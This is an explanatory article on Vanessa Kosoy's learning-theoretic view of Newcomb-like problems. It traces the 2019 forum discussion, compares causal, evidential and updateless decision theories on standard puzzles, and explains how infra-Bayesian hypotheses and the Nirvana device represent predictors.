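# Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic view of Newcomb-like problems

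## What was the 2019 discussion about, and who wrote what?

On 23 August 2019, Lukas Finnveden posted a short essay, *Formalising decision theory is hard*, to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Decision theory is the study of which choice is best for an agent given what it believes and wants. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematics of learning agents, wrote the top-scoring comment. She argued that nobody can say how an agent should decide without also saying how it learns its model of the world. From 2020 she and Alexander Appel built on that idea in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. Kosoy wrote only comments under the essay, though readers sometimes credit the essay itself to her.

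The essay was written on 22 August 2019, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, gave everyone at its summer fellows programme the whole day to write up ideas for the forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists more than thirty posts from that day, including this one under Finnveden's name. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) did not include it among its six highlights. In the discussion below the essay, Kosoy's main questioner was Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI. Finnveden commented once, to point out that Kosoy had swapped the names of two theories. She agreed and thanked him.

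### Newcomb's problem and the rival theories

These theories disagree about a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Such a predictor is usually called Omega. A Newcomb-like problem is any decision problem in which part of the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice or policy.

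An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal consequences. It can't now change what is in box B, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the chance that box B is full, so it two-boxes. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, given the evidence that choosing the act provides. It expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if it one-boxes but only $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 if it two-boxes, so it one-boxes.

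Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits updateless decision theory (UDT) to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. A UDT agent compares policies, which are rules that fix its action after every possible series of observations. It picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, then follows that policy whatever it observes. In Newcomb's problem, it picks the one-boxing policy. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a closely related theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome, given that an accurate predictor's forecast would change with that output.

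### Finnveden's three points

Finnveden was confident that Yudkowsky and Soares had the right answers to the standard puzzles. He had once been satisfied with that and regarded the rest as formalism, and his essay explains why he changed his mind.

He writes that CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT are clusters of ideas, each with several attempted formalisms that may not recommend the same acts. Logical induction decision theory, for example, keeps EDT's rule for choosing but adds a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Modal UDT, another candidate, works with formal proofs. Some formalisms make the clusters coincide, and Demski argues for a view of this kind in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). He had earlier held that CDT and EDT agree as long as the agent gives every action some chance of happening, and cases in which an action has probability zero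 led him to the broader claim. Verdicts such as "UDT pays" or "FDT refuses" are therefore about informal ideas, and may not hold for a given formalism.

Finnveden next worries about logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what would be the case if a mathematical fact, such as the output of a particular program, were different. FDT needs them because an agent weighs its options by supposing that the function it runs gives different outputs. But if the agent will in fact one-box, the function's output is "one-box", and it can no more output "two-box" than 6288 + 1048 can equal something other than 7336. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, and that there was no satisfactory theory of what would happen if it took another.

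The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), illustrates the problem. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would both be empty and contain a million. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the lack of a definition for logical counterfactuals is their theory's main drawback relative to CDT, but they consider it a technical problem, since people often reason about unsettled mathematical claims and do it tolerably well. That shows that some heuristic exists, but it doesn't supply the definition. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) still left logical counterfactuals to future work, along with a measure of how similar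 two algorithms are. Finnveden doubts that a natural definition exists. He thinks an arbitrary one would do harm, because some formalisms work only if every agent knows that the others use sufficiently similar algorithms.

Finnveden's remaining point is that the puzzles are far simpler than the situations they stand for. They feature exact copies in symmetric positions, or pure predictors whose intentions everybody knows. He contrasts these with distant civilisations that cannot communicate but might still cooperate by reasoning about one another, a case that agreement about Newcomb's problem does little to settle. The civilisations' algorithms might be more or less alike, they might or might not be trying to predict each other, and they would have many more options than cooperating or defecting.

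### Blackmail, mugging and transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem favours EDT over CDT, while XOR blackmail favours CDT over EDT. In XOR blackmail, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. Suppose the rumour has a 1% chance of being true. An honest predictor finds out whether it is true, predicts how the agent would respond to a certain letter, and then decides whether to send it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor explains in the letter that she knows whether the house has termites, and that she writes if and only if one of two conditions holds: (i) the house has no termites and the agent will respond to the letter by paying $1,000, or (ii) the house has termites and the agent will refuse to pay.

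When the letter arrives, an EDT agent reasons that if she pays, condition (i) must hold and the house has no termites, whereas if she refuses, condition (ii) must hold and it is infested. Losing $1,000 is much better news than an infestation, so she pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't remove termites. A UDT agent also refuses, but she decides by comparing policies. Her policy affects how often she gets the letter but not how often she gets termites, which cost her $10,000 on average either way. If her policy is to pay, the letter comes whenever there are no termites, and she loses another 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average. If her policy is to refuse, the letter comes only when the house is infested, and she loses only the $10,000.

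Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version of the puzzle had more lopsided stakes. Their agent trades shares, faces a 0.4% risk of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and receives a demand for $100 million. A policy of paying costs the agent about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for refusing.

Neither CDT nor EDT does well in counterfactual mugging, which Nesov (2009) introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. When the coin lands tails, a CDT agent refuses to pay, because paying causes only a loss. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows the coin landed tails and would learn nothing good from having paid. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying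 has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. To rule out easy reasons to pay, Nesov specifies that the agent had no warning, and so could not bind itself in advance, and that it will never meet Omega again. One commenter remarked that paying would seem much less strange in a repeated game.

Transparent Newcomb, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same payoffs as the original problem but lets the agent see into both boxes. In the version relevant here, Omega puts the million in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. Other writers make the rule depend on what the agent would do on seeing box B empty, which changes the best policy. Faced with two full boxes, CDT and EDT agents take both, since they can see that the million is there. A UDT agent takes only box B, because having that policy leads Omega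 to put the million there.

Schwarz defends two-boxers on the grounds that anyone who sees a million dollars ends up $1,000 richer by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people inclined to do so will hardly ever see a million dollars. Schwarz is judging the act once the agent has seen the boxes, while they are judging the policy across everything the agent might see. The contrast is sharper with a perfect predictor, because an agent that would two-box on seeing a full box never sees one. A perfect predictor also creates a problem for EDT, because if a full box guarantees one-boxing, two-boxing has probability zero and EDT cannot evaluate it by the news it would bring. EDT's verdict therefore depends on the predictor having at least a slight chance of error.

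The amounts below are average results for a predictor that almost never errs.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes: $1,000 | Takes box B: $1,000,000 | Takes box B: $1,000,000 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses: −$10,000 | Pays: −$10,990 | Refuses: −$10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses: $0 | Refuses: $0 | Pays: $4,950 |
| Transparent Newcomb | Takes both boxes: $1,000 | Takes both boxes: $1,000 | Takes box B: $1,000,000 |

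### The vocabulary of learning

In all four puzzles, the agent knows from the start how Omega behaves. Kosoy's comments draw on reinforcement learning (RL), where the agent may start out knowing nothing about how its actions affect its rewards. An RL agent interacts with an environment over many steps. At each step, it acts, receives an observation and a reward, and can use its whole history to choose the next action.

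Comparing policies requires a single number for the value of a long stream of rewards. This number is usually calculated with a time discount γ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If the reward at step t is rₜ, the value of the stream is (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). A reward fifty steps away has about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate reward when γ = 0.9, and about 95% when γ = 0.999. Regret is the difference between the value an agent obtains and the value it could have obtained if it had known the true hypothesis from the start and followed the best policy for it.

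Suppose two slot machines pay 50 and 60 cents a play on average. An agent that does not know which is which has to try both, and a hundred plays on the worse machine cost it about $10. If the agent discounts the future steeply, those early plays are nearly all that counts. As γ approaches 1, they become negligible compared with the long future in which the agent plays the better machine, and regret tends to zero. When Kosoy says that an agent "converges" to some behaviour, she means in this limit, not that γ stays fixed while time goes to infinity. An agent that cares mainly about the next thousand years gains little from playing well a million years from now. The guarantee also assumes that mistakes are recoverable. Kosoy treats "traps", errors that do permanent damage, as a separate problem.

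Proofs that regret tends to zero commonly assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability and shifts weight towards those that predict its observations well. If one of the hypotheses is true, evidence can lead the agent to it, or at least to predictions just as good. Otherwise, the agent may come to favour a hypothesis that predicts most things well but is wrong about the consequences of an action it seldom tries.

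Realizability is in doubt in a world that contains Omega. Suppose Omega predicts the agent's choice by working through the agent's reasoning. A full model of that world has to produce Omega's prediction, so it has to reproduce that reasoning too. The agent would then have to run its entire decision process as one part of that same process, while also computing the rest of the world, and the copy inside the model would have to do the same. No finite amount of computation is enough for this. Kosoy describes the environment as "more complex than the agent". The agent can still hold a narrower hypothesis, such as one that gives the frequency of termites but doesn't predict when letters arrive. However, an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to every observation, including the letters.

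## Why does Kosoy say a decision theory must explain how its model is learned?

In her comment under Finnveden's essay, Kosoy calls the usual approach to decision theory confused, both at MIRI and in academic philosophy. On that approach, the agent already has a model of the world, often a diagram of causes and effects, and the theorist asks only what the agent should do given that model. Kosoy thinks the theorist can't ignore how the agent learned the model. In her view, a type of model is meaningful only together with an algorithm that learns models of that type.

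In Newcomb's problem, whoever poses the problem gives a CDT agent its causal diagram, which has no arrow from the agent's choice to the contents of box B because the predictor, Omega, has already left. An agent on its own has only a record of its actions and observations, so whether its diagram includes that arrow depends on how it infers the diagram from the record. Until that procedure is specified, the rule "choose the act with the best causal consequences" doesn't determine what the agent will do. The agent must also learn that Omega predicts well, because "realistic agents have to learn everything they know". Learning normally takes a series of events, so Kosoy replaces each puzzle with an iterated version, in which the agent meets Omega repeatedly.

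Demski agreed that deciding and learning belong together. Five years later, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) gave an example of how much UDT's recommendations depend on the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it will live on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act on what she has observed, which UDT advises against. If the reward is large enough, a UDT agent on Earth refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, however long it has lived there. The claim that UDT agents pay therefore assumes a prior that excludes possibilities like Lizard World. But an agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior, which will contain many strange possibilities.

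Chris Leong, another commenter, objected that one can use a model that separates deciding from learning without believing that they are separate. Calculus, for example, treats space as infinitely divisible, but its formula for the volume of a sphere is useful whether or not space really is. Kosoy did not answer him. His point holds for much of ordinary decision theory, since someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella loses little by taking the forecast as given. But the sphere formula can be checked by measuring how much water a ball displaces, while a theory of Newcomb's problem that separates deciding from learning has no such check, because CDT and EDT have different standards for the right answer. Kosoy's proposal provides a check by measuring how much an agent earns when it has to find out about Omega for itself.

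### Newcomb's problem, repeated

Kosoy writes that any RL algorithm ends up one-boxing in iterated Newcomb, because one-boxing earns more money. For example, if a learner averages what each choice has paid against a predictor with 99% accuracy, its averages approach the figures an EDT agent computes, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The learner therefore comes to prefer one-boxing.

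Finnveden said that model-free RL, which learns what acts are worth without modelling how the environment works, learns the EDT policy in most or all situations. He wasn't sure why Kosoy had said that RL looks like CDT. She explained that in an RL agent's model, past acts and observations cause the present observation, but nothing causes the acts, which the agent chooses freely. These causal links are not the physical ones, and the agent comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear in it.

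Finnveden credited his view to "Caspar", presumably Caspar Oesterheld. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that repeats whatever has worked well in similar problems ends up following EDT. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial. He also helped find where this reasoning stops applying.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate the value of each act in each situation and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. It notes that the problem is an ordinary RL environment if Omega predicts the act itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way that Omega fails to foresee. Kosoy's claim holds in that case. In the paper's own version, Omega knows only the agent's policy, which is the probability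 that the agent one-boxes.

Call that probability p, and suppose Omega fills box B with probability p. The chance that the box is full is then the same whichever act the agent's random draw selects. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 × p on average, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. At p = 0.9, the learner's estimates approach $900,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. Both estimates fall as p falls, but the estimate for two-boxing stays $1,000 higher. The learner drifts towards always two-boxing, which earns $1,000 a round, although always one-boxing would earn $1,000,000.

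Bell and colleagues borrow a term from philosophy and call a policy ratifiable (in their stronger sense) if every act it ever selects is among the best acts available to an agent following that policy. They prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, provided that the learner eventually picks the acts it rates highest and that its ratings become accurate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. The proof doesn't cover a learner that stops trying two-boxing early, because its rating for that act may never become accurate. Such a learner could keep one-boxing, but only because it hasn't learned that two-boxing would earn it an extra $1,000.

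Some learners also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if Death, who knows his policy, has gone to the same one. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. Bell and colleagues point out that a common type of learner, which takes the act it rates highest except in occasional random trials, never mixes its choices evenly, so it can't converge to that policy.

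The claim about "any RL algorithm" is therefore too strong, because the result depends on whether the algorithm assigns values to acts or to whole policies. In the version above, a policy of one-boxing with probability p has an expected payoff of $1,000 + $999,000 × p, so a learner that compared policies would move towards p = 1. Bell and colleagues mention such learning as a possible solution but leave open how practical it is. They also consider their version the more realistic one for AI, since a program can act at least pseudo-randomly, and anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

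Kosoy had noticed the exception herself in 2019. Later in the thread she wrote that a perfect predictor requires either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. If Omega responds to the probability instead, she thought, a suitable hypothesis exists but would be complex and hard for the agent to learn from experience.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses well in this version. Their predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing and has an adjustable accuracy. The transparent box holds $1 and the other may hold $10, so one-boxing is better when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and two-boxing is better when it is below. The agent picks the better policy in both cases. However, they gave it the full payoffs and the predictor's accuracy,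 so, as they write, "there is nothing to be learned". The experiment shows that an agent with the right model can act on it, which Kosoy's critics can accept.

An agent may be unable to learn that model from experience. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski observes that experiments alone can't distinguish between the competing hypotheses when an act's payoff depends on which acts the agent is taking. An agent that always one-boxes never sees what two-boxing would have brought, and if it two-boxes often enough to find out, it changes what Omega does. Demski expects that a proof that CDT-like agents learn successfully would have to assume that no Newcomb-like problems occur.

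### Two incomplete models of the blackmailer

In each round of iterated XOR blackmail, a letter arrives or doesn't, the agent pays or doesn't, and the house has termites or doesn't. The difficulty is that an ordinary hypothesis would have to predict the letters. Kosoy addresses this with incomplete models, which specify some features of the environment and leave the rest open. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which announced her earlier paper on forecasting with such models, defines them as convex sets of probability distributions, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), she gave the example of a world that consists of an endless string of bits. An agent can hypothesize that every second bit is zero, and this can be true and useful even if no computer could predict the remaining bits.

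She describes two incomplete models of the blackmail. The termite-rate model (Φ₁) fixes the chance of termites at p, regardless of letters and payments, and leaves open when letters arrive. The payment model (Φ₂) contains only the rule that if the agent pays, there will be no termites. Paying doesn't physically prevent termites, but no observation ever contradicts the rule, because Omega writes to a payer only when the house has no termites.

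The choice between the models depends on how much each can guarantee. With a 1% risk of termites and $1,000,000 of damage, an agent that refuses to pay is guaranteed to lose at most $10,000 a round on average under the termite-rate model. An agent that pays might get a letter every round and lose $11,000. The payment model guarantees almost nothing, because the letter may never come, and then the agent never gets to pay and the house may have termites every time.

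| Average per round | Policy of refusing | Policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed by the termite-rate model | −$10,000 | −$11,000 |
| Guaranteed by the payment model | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Actual result | −$10,000 | −$10,990 |

Kosoy claims that an agent that can learn the termite-rate model will converge to an average of at least −$10,000. An agent that kept paying would average −$10,990, so the agent must eventually refuse to pay. It may still regard the payment model as true, but the payoff that model guarantees is too low to affect what the agent does.

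Kosoy's wording of the termite-rate model suggests that the risk is 1% whether or not a letter has arrived. But Omega writes to an agent that refuses to pay only when the house is infested, so that agent has termites every time it gets a letter. The 1% rate is still true across all rounds together, which is all the guarantee requires. Kosoy said she believed RL with incomplete models solves both iterated puzzles, and offered this sketch when Demski asked how. She gave no proof in the thread, and Demski did not dispute the sketch.

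### Counterfactual mugging and commitments that expire

In 2019, Kosoy did not think the same method worked for counterfactual mugging. Omega's payment after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails, and her space of models contained no hypothesis of that form. She also found it unclear how any agent could learn such a fact from observation. The agent does nothing after heads that it could connect with the $10,000, and after tails it can see that paying costs $100 and brings nothing. An agent that attributes results to its preceding actions will therefore learn to refuse to pay.

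Kosoy's solution was to let the agent precommit, which means binding itself before the coin toss to pay if the coin lands tails. The agent can then commit in some rounds and not in others, and learn that committing earns $4,950 a round on average, while not committing earns nothing. In Nesov's original puzzle, the agent gets no warning and so can't precommit, which means this solution addresses a related but different problem. By the time of the AXRP interview, Kosoy was calling precommitment an "external crutch" that classical decision theories need, and she had an infra-Bayesian solution that didn't use it.

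Demski worried that an agent would make foolish commitments before it knew much about the world, and "screw itself up forever". Kosoy answered that commitments have to expire after some finite time. Demski disliked an arbitrary cutoff, and Kosoy suggested that the agent might choose any finite limit as it went along. Demski added more elaborate schemes, such as naming a date by which the agent will name the limit. But whichever scheme the agent used, he expected a trade-off he had seen in his own work on logical induction, where an agent that fixes its policy after little thought gets more of the benefit of UDT but takes longer to become any good. He wanted a standard of regret that would show which schemes are good, but neither he nor Kosoy had one.

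Kosoy also doubted that the problem was "fair", meaning that any sophisticated agent should be able to solve it. An agent that suspected it might face such a mugging could build a successor capable of precommitting, and she did not think rationality required more. Demski conceded that it was reasonable to call such problems unfair, though he still hoped for a better kind of commitment. He thought the case for updateless choice was strong wherever the agent's prior is meaningful, and that working less well elsewhere was no reason to abandon it altogether.

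### When the agent can outthink the predictor

Kosoy and Demski spent most of the thread on a variant called agent simulates predictor, in which Omega is much slower than the agent. The agent can therefore work out Omega's prediction before choosing. Once it has, the contents of box B look settled, and taking both boxes looks better. A slow Omega may still foresee this and leave box B empty, in which case the agent ends up poorer because it can think more.

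Demski feared that Kosoy's learner would never settle in an iterated version of Newcomb's problem. While two-boxing, it would expect to earn more by one-boxing if it believed a model in which its choice controls Omega, but once it one-boxed, it would expect $1,000 more from two-boxing under a model in which its choice makes no difference. Kosoy replied that the result depends on how Omega predicts. If Omega learns from the agent's past choices, a weak Omega is simple enough for the agent to model completely, so the agent learns that one-boxing for long enough fills the box, and it one-boxes. If Omega analyses only the agent's source code, the agent converges to two-boxing.

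Kosoy did not regard that as a failure. She had once joked that a one-line program that always defects could include a comment saying that it defects only because it knows its opponent will. Nothing the opponent does could change the program's behaviour, so it is absurd to call it a weak predictor. Demski accepted that some predictors are too weak for the agent to care about. Nesov leaned towards Kosoy's view but thought the case could help explain commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before others do. His reason was that a predictor that gives up has in effect committed itself.

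Demski then supposed that the agent meets a learning Omega so rarely, and discounts the future so steeply, that $1,000 now outweighs a full box next time. If Omega simply goes by the agent's last choice, the next meeting has to count for less than a thousandth of the present one. Kosoy said that such an agent should two-box because it prefers the immediate gain. Demski agreed for an Omega whose first guess is fixed, but he resisted the general conclusion because the same agent would like to have been a predictable one-boxer and would commit to one-boxing next time if it could. Kosoy considered the case marginal anyway, since an agent that starts out ignorant must discount the future slowly to have time to learn.

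A shallow discount doesn't help if the agent expects never to face another Newcomb-like problem. One-boxing then can't affect any future box, so the agent two-boxes, and even a slow Omega can predict this. If the agent knows in advance which meeting will be the last, it also has no reason to one-box in the second-to-last, because doing so can't improve the last one. The same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting.

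Kosoy asked how an agent meeting Omega for the first time would know that Omega predicts well. It might know from having met many predictors before, but then it would also have learned that one-boxing fills the box. She added that an agent with far more computing power than Omega could work out Omega's prediction and do the opposite, so one can't just assume that Omega is accurate. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no reason to. He pictured an agent that practises on smaller problems before the real one and finds that it sometimes does better by deciding early, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning.

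Kosoy thought this "sort of reasonable" and sketched how her kind of agent could learn it. The agent can run programs on a computer that it treats as part of its environment. It plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which she regards as essentially Newcomb's problem with cooperation in place of one-boxing. At the start of each round, Omega sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds as long as the agent runs no program that needs too much computation for Omega to simulate. If it fails, Omega may defect. The agent can then learn an incomplete model in which Omega cooperates if the agent cooperates and avoids such programs. Doing both guarantees the agent the payoff of mutual cooperation. If nobody can exploit Omega, no policy gets a higher payoff, so the agent converges to cooperating and avoiding programs that Omega can't simulate.

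The agent might also learn exactly how Omega's move depends on the agent's internal state. Kosoy argued that this would not lead the agent to defect, because a model of Omega alone does not specify the agent's own future state. The model therefore guarantees only the payoff of mutual defection and, like the payment model in XOR blackmail, has no effect on behaviour.

Demski did not reply to the construction. It addresses his concern that the agent would keep switching, if Omega knows the agent's code and random bits and the agent can learn how running a program affects Omega. But the agent learns this over many rounds with the same Omega, so the construction does not settle his case of a single last encounter.

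## How does infra-Bayesian theory represent a predictor?

Kosoy's incomplete models could describe the sender of the letter in XOR blackmail, but not a mugger whose payment depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Infra-Bayesianism can describe both. It began when Appel set out to gather Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models into one short article, but found that the mathematics didn't really work. Kosoy then came across a more general theory that contained her earlier ideas as special cases, and they published it in August 2020 after about five months' work. Appel wrote the text and filled in the proofs, and credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems. That account doesn't mention Finnveden's essay or Kosoy's comment under it, and there is no sign that either prompted the work.

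In MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter*, Demski introduced the theory as a new approach to reinforcement learning that should let researchers prove theorems relevant to safety. Kosoy told AXRP that its basis, imprecise probability, was already used in mathematical economics, though she had read little about it when she had the idea. She and Appel connected imprecise probability to reinforcement learning and generalised it so that an agent could update its beliefs consistently.

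### Judging a policy by its worst case

In the simplest case, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, as in 2019. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, a state that economists call Knightian uncertainty. It works out what each policy would earn on average under the least favourable member, then picks the policy for which that figure is highest. If E is the set of environments that the hypothesis allows and U is the agent's utility, the agent picks the policy π that maximises

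min over e in E of 𝔼[U | π, e].

This is the maximin rule. Kosoy and Appel attribute the minimum to Murphy, an imagined adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment in the set. The agent's policy therefore affects which environment it faces, and the theory's treatment of predictors depends on this.

Aryal and colleagues give a simple example without a predictor. Two slot machines each pay 1 or nothing. The chance of a payout can change on every play for unknown reasons, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 on one machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the other. Murphy would set both chances to their minimum, so the agent plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the chances before it can choose. A uniform prior favours the second machine, but some priors favour the first. The infra-Bayesian agent would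 stay with the second machine even if the first had paid better for a long time, because under this hypothesis past payouts don't help predict the next one.

One reader of the 2020 posts was suspicious of choosing by the worst case, since he might have a stroke in the next few seconds but didn't plan his life around that. Kosoy replied that the agent applies the maximin rule only within each hypothesis, then averages the worst-case values, weighted by its prior over many hypotheses. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the risk of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds. A hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount.

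### Remembering the branches that did not happen

The maximin rule makes it harder to learn from an observation. Appel illustrates this with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, the agent earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

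Before the toss, the best policy is to say "tails" however the coin lands. It earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up earns 1 in COPY but 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin lands heads and the agent ignores what it would have earned on tails, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

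Kosoy and Appel solve this by carrying forward what the agent would have earned on the branch that did not happen. An agent that says "tails" after tails has already secured ½ × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding those amounts restores the original ranking.

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
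| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The members of a hypothesis therefore have to hold more information than a probability distribution. In the notation of Aryal and colleagues, each is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a constant. The pair gives a payoff function f the value λ𝔼[f] + b, with the expectation taken under μ. When the agent observes something, it removes from λμ the histories that the observation rules out and adds their expected payoff to b. It then rescales the whole set. The remaining part of λμ also reflects how probable the observation was under μ, so a distribution that gave it a 50% chance counts for more than one that gave it 1%. If the set has only one member, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

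Kosoy and Appel proved that this update is dynamically consistent, meaning the agent's later self ranks the remaining options as its earlier self would have. But to calculate b, the agent must know what it would have done on every branch that did not happen. Appel calls this a theoretical ideal that real agents don't meet.

Another reader asked why the later self, who can see the coin, should defer to the earlier one. Kosoy answered that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective too. She added that regret is defined from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed for low regret should stay consistent with its starting point.

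### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

A hypothesis in ordinary RL specifies what the agent observes after each action. It can't include the rule "Omega predicts what I will do", because the agent's policy isn't one of its inputs. Kosoy and Appel instead define a separate environment for each possible policy, in which Omega expects that policy. Newcomb's problem needs two environments. In one, Omega expects one-boxing and has filled box B, and in the other it expects two-boxing and has left the box empty.

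These two environments are not enough to make the agent one-box. If it one-boxes, Murphy could choose the environment where the box is empty, so the worst case is $0, while two-boxing always brings at least $1,000. Kosoy and Appel therefore add a rule that an agent whose action contradicts the prediction goes to Nirvana, where its reward is infinite.

| | Omega expects one-boxing | Omega expects two-boxing | Worst case |
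|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Agent two-boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy never picks an environment that leads to Nirvana, so the worst case is always one in which Omega has predicted correctly, and so the agent one-boxes. The agent also never observes anything that conflicts with its belief in Nirvana, since a perfect predictor never lets it get there. Kosoy and Appel require that Murphy can avoid Nirvana whatever the agent's policy, so that the agent doesn't neglect everything else to pursue it.

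With infinite reward, the construction works only for deterministic policies. An agent that one-boxed with probability one half would contradict either prediction half the time, so both environments would have infinite expected value. Kosoy and Appel instead treat randomness as part of the environment. The agent can consult a random number generator, but some of its hypotheses may be that the generator is biased or that Omega can read it.

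### From infinite reward to contradiction

Kosoy told AXRP that she introduced Nirvana as an "ad hoc" device and that she and Appel later found a better interpretation of it. If a hypothesis can contain an empty set of distributions, that set can represent an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so an impossible event automatically has the value they had assigned to Nirvana. Appel later reached a similar result by starting with a hypothesis about the whole world, including the agent, and converting it into one about what happens if the agent follows a given policy. The most obvious way to convert it produces a state of maximum utility without anyone having to add one.

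Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a series of introductory posts, does not use Nirvana. Its fifth part uses "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1. Gelb interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. At the start of each round, the state of the environment includes the policy that Omega expects, and the agent is completely uncertain about which policy that is. As long as the agent acts as expected, events follow the rules of the problem. If it acts otherwise, the probability of that branch drops to zero. After the round, the agent is again completely uncertain about the prediction.

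Gelb measures outcomes by loss, where 0 is the best possible outcome and 1 the worst, so Murphy maximizes expected loss. A branch that has disappeared adds nothing to the loss, so it counts as if the agent had received the best possible outcome there. This makes it a bounded form of Nirvana.

### Counterfactual mugging without precommitment

In counterfactual mugging, as before, Omega asks for money after tails and may pay after heads. Receiving $10,000 has a loss of 0, paying $100 has a loss of 1, and receiving nothing has a loss of 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.99.

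Suppose the agent's policy is to pay. If Omega expects payment, the expected loss is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If Omega expects a refusal, the agent gets nothing after heads. After tails it pays, which contradicts the prediction, so that branch disappears. The expected loss is then ½ × 0.99 = 0.495. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the tails branch disappears when Omega expects payment.

| Agent's policy | Loss if Omega expects payment | Loss if Omega expects refusal | Worst case |
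|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse after tails | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Omega again predicts correctly in the worst case for each policy, and the agent chooses to pay. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to the $4,950 that a UDT agent expects, and a loss of 0.99 corresponds to the $0 that a refuser gets.

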